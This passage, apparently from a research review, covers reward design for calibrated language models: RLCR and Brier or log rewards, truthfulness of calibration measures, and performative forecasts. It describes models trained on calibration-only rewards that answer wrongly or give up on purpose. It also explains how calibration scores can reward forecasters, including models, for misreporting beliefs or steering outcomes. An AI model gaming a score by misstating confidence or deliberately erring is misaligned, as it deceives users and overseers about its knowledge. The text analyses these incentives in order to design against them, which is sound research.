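Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same incentives as halving the correctness reward. Compared with rewarding correctness only, it reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the prediction that wrong answers earn more reward when the odds of being right are poor. Log loss, which has a higher threshold, reduced right answers further. By the end of training, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Unknown" with zero confidence. The training updates would strengthen such answers whether or not the model was pursuing the score, so this doesn't show that it was.

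Some users might prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 20% chance of being right. The doubled penalty has the same break-even point, 50%, as a quiz with t at 0.5. But the reward is the same for "Unknown" and an invented name if both come with zero confidence, so the model has no reason to choose the more helpful one. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should abstain or guess when it lacks information.

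On DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level. The model trained on correctness alone got 53% of the easy problems right, so it must have had a better than even chance on some of them. A model that could identify these would have received more reward by answering them. Training apparently overshot the selective strategy that the theory predicts, and the model learned to give up altogether.

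Meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. Most of the safe rewards gave accuracy close to that of correctness-only training, but one of them, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, reached only 33% on the easy DeepMath problems. The conditions concern where the reward is highest, and a training run can fail to reach that point for other reasons. The conditions also aren't strictly necessary in practice. With the log term scaled down to about a fifth, the reward breaks the third condition only at confidences below about half a percent, and accuracy remained comparable to that of correctness-only training.

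### Rewarding calibration and nothing else

If correctness earns no reward, the optimal strategy is to answer wrongly on purpose whenever the model isn't sure. Damani and colleagues further trained the model already trained on correctness, using the Brier penalty alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Tan and colleagues also got near-zero accuracy when they used either the Brier score or log loss without a correctness reward.

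A second version of the Brier-only experiment avoided the collapse. Damani and colleagues applied the updates only to the parts of the output where the model discusses its uncertainty and states its confidence, not to its reasoning or answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08. The reward was the same in both versions, so what the model learns also depends on which parts of the output the updates apply to.

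Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found a similar failure with a reward that doesn't use stated confidence. They sampled eight answers to each question and treated agreement among them as a sign of confidence. For a right answer, the reward is the share of the other seven that agree with it, and for a wrong answer it is the share that disagree. Eight different wrong answers would all get the full reward. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on this reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA without supporting paragraphs fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples.

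The agreement term worked well when combined with a correctness reward. Accuracy rose to 27% and AUROC reached 0.91, compared with 31% and 0.81 for correctness alone. Correctness training treats all wrong answers alike, so a model can learn to repeat the same wrong answer and look confident. The agreement term discourages this by making the model's mistakes vary. It improves calibration by changing the answers, while a Brier reward can do so by changing only the stated confidence.

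### What RLCR taught the model

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with two relevant paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so that some questions couldn't be answered from the text. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence, in that order. The tests below used HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and six other datasets of general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics.

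They also kept the correctness-trained model unchanged and trained separate classifiers to predict whether each of its answers was right, one with log loss and another with the Brier score.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
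| With log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| With Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The difference in HotpotQA accuracy is well within the margin of error of about three points either way. So the calibration term reduced accuracy little, if at all, as the theorem would suggest.

The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because giving every one of the RLCR model's answers a confidence of 62.1%, its accuracy, would bring the ECE to 0. The Brier score would then be 0.235. The RLCR model's actual Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-only model, so a constant confidence would have achieved most of the improvement in Brier score. The rest came from telling right answers from wrong ones, which the AUROC of 0.69 also shows. The model hadn't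 simply learned the base rate, since it used the whole range of confidences, with many between 40% and 80%.

The classifiers show that developers can get most of this calibration on familiar questions without training the answering model for it, but they have to train and run a second large model instead. RLCR had a clearer advantage on the other datasets, at least in AUROC. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty in words, its confidence has to keep up with its changing ability during training, and it can use the same internal representations to answer and to judge its answer. On the other datasets, they tested only the first explanation separately.

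When the RLCR model was told to skip the written analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA. Most of the gain on HotpotQA therefore came from the reward, and the written analysis added a little.

The average over the other datasets hides errors in both directions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the RLCR model was right 91.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been far too cautious. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it was right only 12.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.34, so it was far too confident. It stated lower confidence on the harder set, but the difference was much too small. The correctness-only model had a better ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, because stating 100% confidence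 is almost right when nine answers in ten are correct.

To be consistent, a model's confidences in different answers to a question should sum to at most 1 when only one answer can be right. For the model rewarded for calibration, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA. They were often higher on unfamiliar datasets, so the model could still be confident in two contradictory answers, although less so than the correctness-only model.

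RLCR's effect on calibration varies across other models. It reduced HotpotQA ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. In both cases, accuracy was within a point of that from correctness-only training.

Damani and colleagues also trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. With RLCR, average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% when only correctness was rewarded, and the ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26. The separate classifiers matched this ECE and were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. The RLCR model's written analyses were rather generic. To improve them, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, before applying RLCR.

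This variant had an ECE of 0.08 on mathematics and the best calibration on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.18. But its accuracy on those other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR and 52.5% for correctness alone. The experimenters found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. When they added an instruction not to do this on non-mathematical questions, accuracy rose to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned in training on mathematics. The calibration scores did not reveal this problem, because a model can be well calibrated even when it enters the wrong answer after reasoning correctly.

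Yu and colleagues are more critical of training on stated confidence. In their tests with a Llama model, RLCR's confidence varied between responses that gave the same answer, and they argue that such methods calibrate how the model reports confidence rather than its underlying uncertainty. Across three models, RLCR lowered the average ECE but also lowered AUROC compared with the untrained models, which they interpret as a drift towards the constant forecast. The comparison is not quite equivalent, because they measured the untrained models' confidence from agreement among sixteen sampled answers and RLCR's from one stated number. Damani and colleagues, however, found that their model's confidence usually changed little when it evaluated the same answer repeatedly.

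### Do rewards with the same optimum produce the same model?

Every proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. Real models never quite do this, and the rules differ in how heavily they penalise different mistakes. The Brier score penalises overstating a probability by 0.2 exactly as much as understating it by 0.2. Tan and colleagues constructed other safe rewards that penalise one of these mistakes more than the other. In most of their experiments, models were more overconfident when the reward penalised overstating less. The one exception was a Qwen 3 model on DeepMath, where many outputs had an invalid format.

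Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison on real forecasts in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to forecast news events, each with a different proper scoring rule as its reward. Each copy trained for 200 steps on the same 7,076 questions. A typical question was whether a certain politician would win an election. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date, and the outcome came from later reports. Because the model can't influence the event, deliberate error isn't an option, and the reward needs no separate term for correctness.

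The comparison included the Brier, log and spherical scores, and two scores from the beta family, which lets one choose the probabilities at which errors count most. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

The shape of a scoring rule affects training because each update compares eight forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the event happens, raising a forecast from 5% to 15% improves the Brier score twice as much as raising it from 50% to 60%, and improves the log score six times as much. A model trained on the log score therefore gets relatively stronger corrections when it gives a very low probability to something that then happens.

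Turtel and colleagues tested each copy on 965 held-out questions, with five forecasts per question. The log scores here have the opposite sign from log loss, so values closer to zero are better:

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
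| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

The event happened in 28.5% of the questions, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model did better than that, and training with each of the five rewards improved its score further. Four of the five trained models had Brier scores within about 0.003 of each other. The model trained with Beta(8,8) did somewhat worse, and its ECE was almost as high as before training. The models differed much more in output length, with the longest outputs about seven times as long as the shortest.

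To find out where the gains came from, Turtel and colleagues split the improvement in the Brier score into bias, information and noise. *Bias* is a systematic tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. *Information* is how far the forecasts vary with what actually happens, and *noise* is variation unrelated to it. This split serves a similar purpose to Murphy's, but it comes from a statistical model of the forecasts, so the components are estimates. Each figure is a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and positive values are improvements:

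| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The log and Brier models have almost the same total, about 9.9%, but the log model's forecasts became steadier while the Brier model's became more informative. In every row, more than half of the total comes from reducing bias. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model, which helps by itself when only about a quarter of the events happen. Giving low probabilities more often requires less knowledge of particular events than improving the information component does.

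Each of these models came from a single training run, so some of the differences could be luck. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. The Brier model had led slightly on Brier score in the first comparison, but this time the log models had the better average, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Their average ECE was also better, 0.043 against 0.066, and average AUROC was identical. Brier scores for the three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the two averages. There is therefore no good evidence that training on the Brier score produces a better Brier score than training on the log score.

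The difference in the kind of error persisted across the three seeds, with the Brier models again having more information and the log models having less bias and less noise. Each of these differences has a probability above 99.9% under the statistical model, but that figure is based on six training runs of one base model. The spherical and beta rewards had only one run each.

Output length may explain part of the pattern. In the five-way comparison, the Brier and Beta(8,8) models wrote the longest outputs and gained the most information. Longer reasoning might have helped them pick up more from the news articles. The scoring rule would then have affected the forecasts by changing how much the models wrote. With five runs, this could also be a coincidence, and nobody has yet compared the rules with output length held fixed.

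## Can a calibration target reward a forecaster for misreporting its beliefs?

RLCR can rely on the Brier score to reward honesty, but calibration measures such as ECE don't guarantee this. A forecaster who has correct beliefs and reports them will usually have a small calibration error in the long run. But if she is rewarded for a small error, the easiest way to get one may be to report something she doesn't believe.

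A two-day example shows how expected calibration error (ECE) can reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. On Monday she said there was a 50% chance of rain, and it rained. On Tuesday she knows it will stay dry. If she honestly says 0%, her 50% group contains only Monday, which is off by 0.5, and her 0% group is exactly right. Her summed error, which is her ECE multiplied by the number of days, is 0.5. If she says 50% again, that group contains one wet day and one dry day, so the differences cancel and her summed error is 0.

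Under the Brier score, her penalty is 0.25 if she says 50% on Tuesday and zero if she says 0%. Each day is scored separately, so misreporting her belief on Tuesday can't make up for bad luck on Monday.

If someone only measures and publishes the calibration error of honest forecasts, the 0.5 is a bit of noise that matters less as the record gets longer. It becomes a problem when the forecaster's reward depends on that error. A model can then learn to misreport without any intention to deceive. If it sometimes repeats "50%" after a wet day, and those runs score better, training will strengthen the habit.

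### Repairing bad luck

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, show that the same trick works over sequences of any length. Suppose a forecaster knows that in every three-day block, a fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day, the second day is always dry and the third is always wet. Over 300 days, an honest forecaster says 50% on the 100 coin-flip days. The number of wet days among them typically differs from 50 by about 4, so her summed error is about 4.

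A strategic forecaster also says 50% on each coin-flip day. If that day turns out wet, she says 50% again on the next day, which she knows will be dry; otherwise she waits and says 50% on the day she knows will be wet. Each set of three days then adds one wet and one dry day to her 50% group, so her calibration error is exactly zero. Her total Brier penalty is 50, compared with 25 for the honest forecaster, because the strategic forecaster said 50% on a hundred days when she knew what the weather would be.

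The problem isn't limited to artificial examples like this one. Haghtalab and colleagues prove a general result for the *smooth calibration error*, which replaces separate groups with weights that change gradually as the stated probability changes. Whenever the events are independent and none is close to certain, an honest forecaster's total error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, while the total error under some dishonest strategy grows far more slowly.

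### Forecasts made all at once

A forecaster who must give all her forecasts before seeing any outcome can't adjust later ones to make up for bad luck, but she can still improve her calibration score by being vague. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose these are 1,000 patients' chances of having a disease, and one doctor knows each chance exactly and reports it.

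No two of her forecasts are the same, so each patient is a separate group with one outcome. For a patient with chance p, the gap between forecast and outcome is 1 − p with probability p and p with probability 1 − p, which averages 2p(1 − p). Averaged over p from 0 to 1, this gives an expected ECE of 1/3, or about 0.33, although every forecast is correct. A second doctor, who says 50% for everybody, has a single group in which about half the patients are ill, so his expected ECE is about 0.01. The first doctor does better on the Brier score, with 0.167 against 0.25.

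Evaluators usually reduce this noise by grouping forecasts into ranges. With ten equal ranges, the honest doctor's expected error falls to about 0.03, but the vague doctor's stays at 0.01. His is lower because chance variation averages out over all 1,000 patients at once, while she has only about a hundred in each range.

Keeping a proper scoring rule in the training objective gives some protection against misreporting. If the objective is the Brier score plus λ times the ECE, and each distinct forecast forms its own group, the vague doctor scores better than the honest one once λ exceeds about 0.26. If the forecasts are grouped into ten ranges instead, λ has to exceed about 4. The safety of a calibration term therefore depends on both its weight and how the forecasts are grouped.

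Calibration measures other than ECE also favour vague forecasts. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that under the standard measures then in use, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. They also note that a forecaster who always says slightly more than 50%, and so is miscalibrated, can have a lower ECE than one who reports the true chances, which vary between 1/3 and 2/3.

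### Defining truthfulness

Haghtalab and colleagues define the honest forecaster as one who always states the true probability of the next event, given everything that has happened so far. Let OPT be the lowest expected error that any strategy could achieve on a given sequence of random events. A measure is (α, β)-*truthful* if, for every possible probability distribution over the events,

honest forecaster's expected error ≤ α × OPT + β

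If α is 1 and β is 0, the measure is exactly truthful, meaning no strategy has a lower expected error than honest forecasting. If α is 2 and β is 0, misreporting can at most halve a forecaster's expected error.

A measure that gives every forecaster a zero is exactly truthful but useless. A calibration measure should therefore also be *complete*, meaning that the average error of correct forecasts shrinks towards zero as they accumulate, and *sound*, meaning that the average error of systematically wrong forecasts does not. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because someone who correctly says 50% for a fair coin scores 0.25 on every toss, however many there are.

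Haghtalab and colleagues checked the existing measures against these requirements. The table gives the worst gaps they found for total error over T forecasts.

| Measure | Complete and sound? | Strategic forecaster's error | Honest forecaster's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Yes | 0 | Grows like T |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration | Yes | 0 | Grows like √T |
| U-calibration | Yes | Stays bounded | Grows like √T |
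| Proper scoring rules | Sound only | No better than honest | Grows like T |

None of the measures was complete, sound and even approximately truthful.

### Not knowing which days will count

Their own measure, the *subsampled smooth calibration error* (SSCE), slightly modifies the smooth calibration error. A coin flip for each day decides whether that day counts, the smooth calibration error is computed on the days that count, and the SSCE is the average over all possible results of the coin flips.

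The two-day example has four equally likely cases: both days count, only Monday does, only Tuesday does, or neither does. An honest forecaster has an error of 0.5 whenever Monday counts, which averages 0.25. If she lies on Tuesday, her error is 0 when both days count or neither does, and 0.5 when only one does, which also averages 0.25. The lie no longer gains anything, because it cancels Monday's error when both days count but adds an equal error when only Tuesday counts.

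Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, in general, the honest forecaster's expected SSCE is at most a constant times the lowest possible, and that the constant doesn't depend on the number of forecasts or on the events. This rules out the extreme cases in the table, where an honest forecaster receives a large penalty and a strategic one receives none. It doesn't show that honesty gets the best score, and a training algorithm will optimize for a small advantage from misreporting as readily as for a large one.

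Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when forecasts are made one after another, no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful, so some advantage to misreporting always remains. Suppose rain depends on a fair coin for ten days and is then certain for ten more. About once in a thousand such sequences, all ten coin-flip days are dry. An honest forecaster then has ten forecasts of 50% without any rain, followed by ten correct forecasts of 100%, and looks badly miscalibrated. If she keeps forecasting 50% instead, it rains on ten of the twenty days, and she looks perfectly calibrated.

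If the sequence is long enough, a complete and sound measure that doesn't depend on the order of the days must give the second record a lower error. A forecaster that lies in this case and is honest in every other therefore does better on average than one that is always honest. Gokul and colleagues extend the proof to measures that do depend on order.

The guaranteed gain is tiny because it depends on a rare run of luck, and the paper also shows how to keep the actual gain tiny. The method is to take an ordinary calibration measure, subtract an allowance for luck, set any negative result to zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The allowance removes most of the benefit of repairing ordinary bad luck, and the Brier term penalizes misreporting. As the sequence grows, the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially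 fast. The drawback is that real miscalibration smaller than the allowance affects the score only through the small Brier term, though the allowance shrinks as forecasts accumulate.

### When exaggerated uncertainty pays

*U-calibration* measures how much worse someone could do by acting on a forecaster's predictions than by acting on the best single fixed probability, chosen in hindsight. This difference is called regret, and U-calibration is the regret for the kind of decision where it is largest. Qiao and Zhao (2025) show in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that U-calibration rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, or hedging.

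Suppose a thousand days each have a 40% chance of rain and another thousand each have a 60% chance. An event organiser benefits from cancelling only if the chance of rain is above a threshold slightly higher than 40%. With honest forecasts, she goes ahead on all the 40% days. About half the time, slightly more of those days turn out wet than expected, and she would have done better to cancel every day, as she would have with a fixed forecast of 50%. An honest forecaster gets a positive error from this bad luck.

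Now suppose the forecaster says 45% and 55% instead. An organiser whose break-even point is just above 45% still goes ahead on the drier days, but she would regret it only if more than 45% of them turned out wet, which has a probability below one in a thousand. An organiser with a break-even point of 42% now cancels every day, as she would with a fixed forecast of 50%, so she has almost no regret either. Her decisions are worse than they would have been with honest forecasts, but U-calibration doesn't measure that loss because it compares her only with people who use a fixed forecast.

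Random subsampling doesn't remove this incentive. Qiao and Zhao also prove that any measure that is suitably complete and limits everyone's regret must be far from truthful on some sequences. Their proof relies on decisions flipping at a sharp threshold, which a tiny change in a forecast can cross. If the true chances contain a little random noise, the conflict largely disappears. For that case they propose *subsampled step calibration*. It adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below a cut-off, uses the cut-off with the largest total, and averages the result over random selections of days. This measure limits regret for every decision and makes honesty close to optimal, although the guarantee weakens slowly as the noise gets smaller.

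### Exact truthfulness in a batch

A calibration measure can be exactly truthful when all forecasts come before any outcome. ECE gives the vague doctor a better score because luck averages out more in large groups than in small ones. Hartline and colleagues remove this advantage by adding up the differences between forecasts and outcomes in each group and squaring the total, without dividing by the group's size. For independent outcomes, the variance of a total is the sum of the variances, so luck adds the same amount to the expected score however the forecasts are grouped.

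Their measure, the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB), uses only two groups. It picks a boundary at random between 0 and 1, separates the forecasts below it from the rest, squares the total difference in each group, adds the two squares and divides by T², where T is the number of forecasts. The ATB is the average of this over all boundaries. Its expected value is

(ATB computed with the true chances instead of the outcomes) + (sum of p(1 − p) over all cases) / T²

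Honest forecasts make the first part zero, and no forecast can affect the second, so nobody can do better than by being honest.

A dishonest forecaster can sometimes do as well as an honest one. If two patients have chances of 20% and 80%, honest forecasts have an expected ATB of 0.08, and so does saying 50% for both, because the two errors cancel. If the patients are a random sample, honesty is strictly best, but only by a little. With 1,000 patients whose chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an honest doctor has an expected ATB of about 0.00017, and one who says 50% for everyone has about 0.00025. This margin has to shrink as the sample grows, because a forecaster who always states the true base rate is calibrated, and completeness requires a calibrated forecaster's error to vanish. Training a model on ATB alone would therefore not reward misreporting, but it would give very little reward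 for learning about individual patients.

The guarantee also fails if the forecaster sees some outcomes before it has made all its forecasts. On the Tuesday of the first example, ATB gives 0.0625 for honestly saying 0% and 0 for saying 50% again. Most tests of machine-learning models are batches, because the model doesn't learn the answer to one test question before it gets the next. Training is less clear, because a model that goes through the same examples several times has in effect already seen some of the outcomes.

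Lu and colleagues extend the approach to questions with more than two possible answers. Squared group totals remain exactly truthful if developers check the probability of every label. More often, developers check only the model's confidence in its top label, and the model can then score better by changing which label comes top. Suppose a picture could have any of twenty labels, with a 50% chance of "cat" and the rest spread evenly over the other nineteen. An honest forecast of 50% for "cat" has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the model instead puts "lynx" on top with a confidence of just over 5%, its top label will nearly always be wrong, but its expected squared error will be only about 0.03.

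The same incentive leads models trained on the Brier penalty alone to give deliberately wrong answers, and the fix is also the same. Lu and colleagues add a term that grows with the share of wrong top labels. For a single honest forecast with probability q of being right, the expected total is q(1 − q) + (1 − q), or 1 − q², so choosing the most likely label always gives the lowest expected total. In a test of n pictures, the added term is at most 1/n, so it barely affects the measurement of calibration.

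They also found a practical benefit of the truthful measures when they compared many saved versions of a small image classifier, trained on different amounts and selections of data. The relation between calibration and prediction quality kept the same direction when they went from 5 groups to 2,000, whereas it reversed with the usual confidence-based error.

### Is calibration a reasonable aim for beliefs?

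Statisticians and philosophers argued about calibration as an aim long before anyone trained a neural network on it. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them accordingly, must expect to be well calibrated in the long run. He considered the implications of this result destructive for coherence.

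Suppose a coherent forecaster finds after many years that it has rained on 60% of the days for which she said 30%. Most people would conclude that her way of forecasting is bad. But her own probabilities gave such a record practically no chance, so they don't allow for the possibility that her method is wrong. Long-run calibration also can't help us choose between two coherent forecasters in advance, because each is sure that she will be the calibrated one, even if they disagree about almost everything.

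The theorem assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Without this feedback, she can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she considers them independent. If she gives 70% to each of a hundred statements that all depend on the same uncertain fact, she should expect either nearly all of them to be true or nearly all to be false, and she would look badly calibrated in both cases.

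Oakes (1985) replied to Dawid by showing that no forecasting system can be calibrated in every possible world. For any system, there is a possible world where the real chance of rain always differs from the forecast. It might be 80% whenever the system forecasts 30%, so in the long run rain would fall on 80% of those days.

Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, asked whether calibration is a good reason to judge one set of probabilities more reliable than another. The disagreement was partly about luck. *The calibration question* argues that someone who regards probabilities as personal degrees of belief may blame some bad results on bad luck, but must weigh this against the possibility that she knew too little. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, gave calibration a more positive role, using agreement with frequencies to justify personal probability itself.

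Luck matters in training because a calibration score over a short record reflects both a forecaster's errors and her luck, and she can often reduce the effect of luck more easily than her errors. She can pool her forecasts or use later forecasts to offset earlier results. A longer record reduces the noise, but she can still score well without knowing much. Calibration makes more sense as a check on whether people can take her probabilities at face value than as her only aim.

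### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike the forecasts discussed so far, forecasts often affect the events they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads, and a forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money. This is called *performative prediction*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines it as prediction that can change the reality it is about, and warns against treating it as another name for Goodhart's law.

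Suppose that if a forecaster reports probability q, the event's chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5q. The only honest report, in the sense that it is still true after people have heard it, is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If she reports 1 instead, the chance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the expected penalty falls to 0.20. The expected penalty for any q is 0.3 − 0.1q, so a higher report always lowers it, and the best report is 1, even though it overstates the chance by 20 percentage points.

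The reason is the uncertainty term, f(1 − f), where f is the event's chance. Here she can reduce it by pushing f away from one half. The term falls by 0.08, which exceeds the penalty of 0.04 for misstating f. Honesty would score better on a calibration measure in this case, because calling an event certain when it happens 80% of the time leaves a gap of 0.2.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses a simple model to show that proper scoring rules can reward this sort of manipulation. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, even when forecasts affect the outcome weakly enough that exactly one report is honest. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts to forecasts, the best-scoring report is almost never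 honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

In their example of a bank run, three forecasts would make themselves true: 10%, 60% and 90%. All three are perfectly calibrated, so calibration can't distinguish between them. On the Brier score, 10% and 90% tie with an expected penalty of 0.09, although 10% keeps the bank fairly safe and 90% probably ruins it. Their formula for the customers' reaction implies that a report of 100% has the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, and produces a run with a probability of 94.6%.

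The best report can be further from the truth when the report has more influence. For an event that either happens or doesn't, Oesterheld and colleagues show that under the Brier score the gap is at most the strength of the influence (0.5 in the example above) times the report's distance from 50%. A forecaster with little influence therefore can't gain much by lying. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, which is large enough to mislead a decision-maker. These were toy worlds with simple linear reactions, so the figure is only a rough guide to other settings.

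Whether training would teach a model to exploit this depends on the model's influence over the outcomes used to score it. Turtel and colleagues' model couldn't influence the news events it forecast, so it couldn't earn a better reward this way. If developers published a model's forecasts and then rewarded it according to what happened, reports of 100% in the bank example would earn better rewards on average and training would reinforce them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists some less direct routes. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might repeatedly keep whichever of several models has the best record. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise to this behaviour once it can influence events.

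### Proposed remedies and what they require

A different scoring rule can help if an event has only two outcomes and the designers know a limit on the forecast's influence. For this case, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a proper scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to honest as the designers like. The rule makes the stakes rise exponentially with the forecast. In their example, a human expert would stand to gain or lose millions of dollars near a forecast of 2/3 but only a few cents near 1/2. A model trained with such a rule might learn to forecast accurately in one range and poorly in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same drawback, and that no rule can provide the guarantee for three or more outcomes.

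Developers can also publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, and train the model to match that frequency as if the forecast had no effect on it. In the example with 0.3 + 0.5q, a first report of 0 leads to a chance of 0.3. Reporting 0.3 leads to 0.45, reporting 0.45 leads to 0.525, and so on towards 0.6, the honest answer. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training procedures of this sort lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, without favouring the most predictable outcome. But if there are several honest forecasts, the result depends on the starting forecast. In the bank example, starting between 10% and 60% leads to 10%, and starting between 60% and 90% leads to 90%.

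People ask for forecasts in order to act on them, so Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, is less concerned about a forecast's influence on events than about the system choosing which forecast to give. If each of several answers would come true once given, a system that picks one is making a decision for its users. An older proposal avoids this problem by having the system estimate how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that somebody does read it, so the estimate describes a situation that doesn't occur.

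Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule, which picks the smallest set that stays correct whichever part of it readers adopt. For simple questions, and with some assumptions about how readers react, this is the range between the chance without any forecast and the value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the bank's chance of a run were 30% without a forecast, the answer would be "10% to 30%", which leaves out the self-fulfilling forecast of 90%. Heitzig also has a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but here it would have to cover everything from 10% to 90%, which tells customers very little. Set-valued forecasts are also difficult to train for, because they are hard to reward with a proper scoring rule.

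*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring only the inaccuracy, (q − f)², without the uncertainty term. In the example, this is zero at 0.6 and 0.04 at 1, so the honest forecast scores better. But nobody observes f, the event's true chance, and a single outcome isn't enough to estimate (q − f)² without bias. Two independent outcomes under the same forecast are enough, because (q − first outcome) × (q − second outcome) equals (q − f)² on average. Forecasting the same kind of event for many similar towns might provide such pairs, but forecasting whether a single bank will fail provides only one outcome.

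They also study conditional forecasts, which are useful when a forecast influences events only through some action. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Then no single forecast can be right, because a high forecast leads to few infections and a low one to many. The forecaster can still correctly say "many infections without distancing, few with it", because neither half of that statement depends on what people do after hearing it.

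But such forecasts can influence which action people choose. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. Under the log score, an honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to the better action and expects a score of −0.69. If she falsely says that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the other one, and her expected score rises to −0.56 because its outcome is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues show that rewarding her partly for how well the decision turns out can fix the incentive, but this requires someone to specify what the decision-maker values.

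Hudson avoids this by using two or more forecasters and rewarding each according to the difference between its score and the average of the others' scores. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, since that raises everyone's score equally. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. If one forecaster understates the better action, another can report it honestly, have it chosen, and outscore the first. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and receives an honest forecast for it. In a toy environment, training on this competitive score also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned, and did so faster than just removing the incentive for it.

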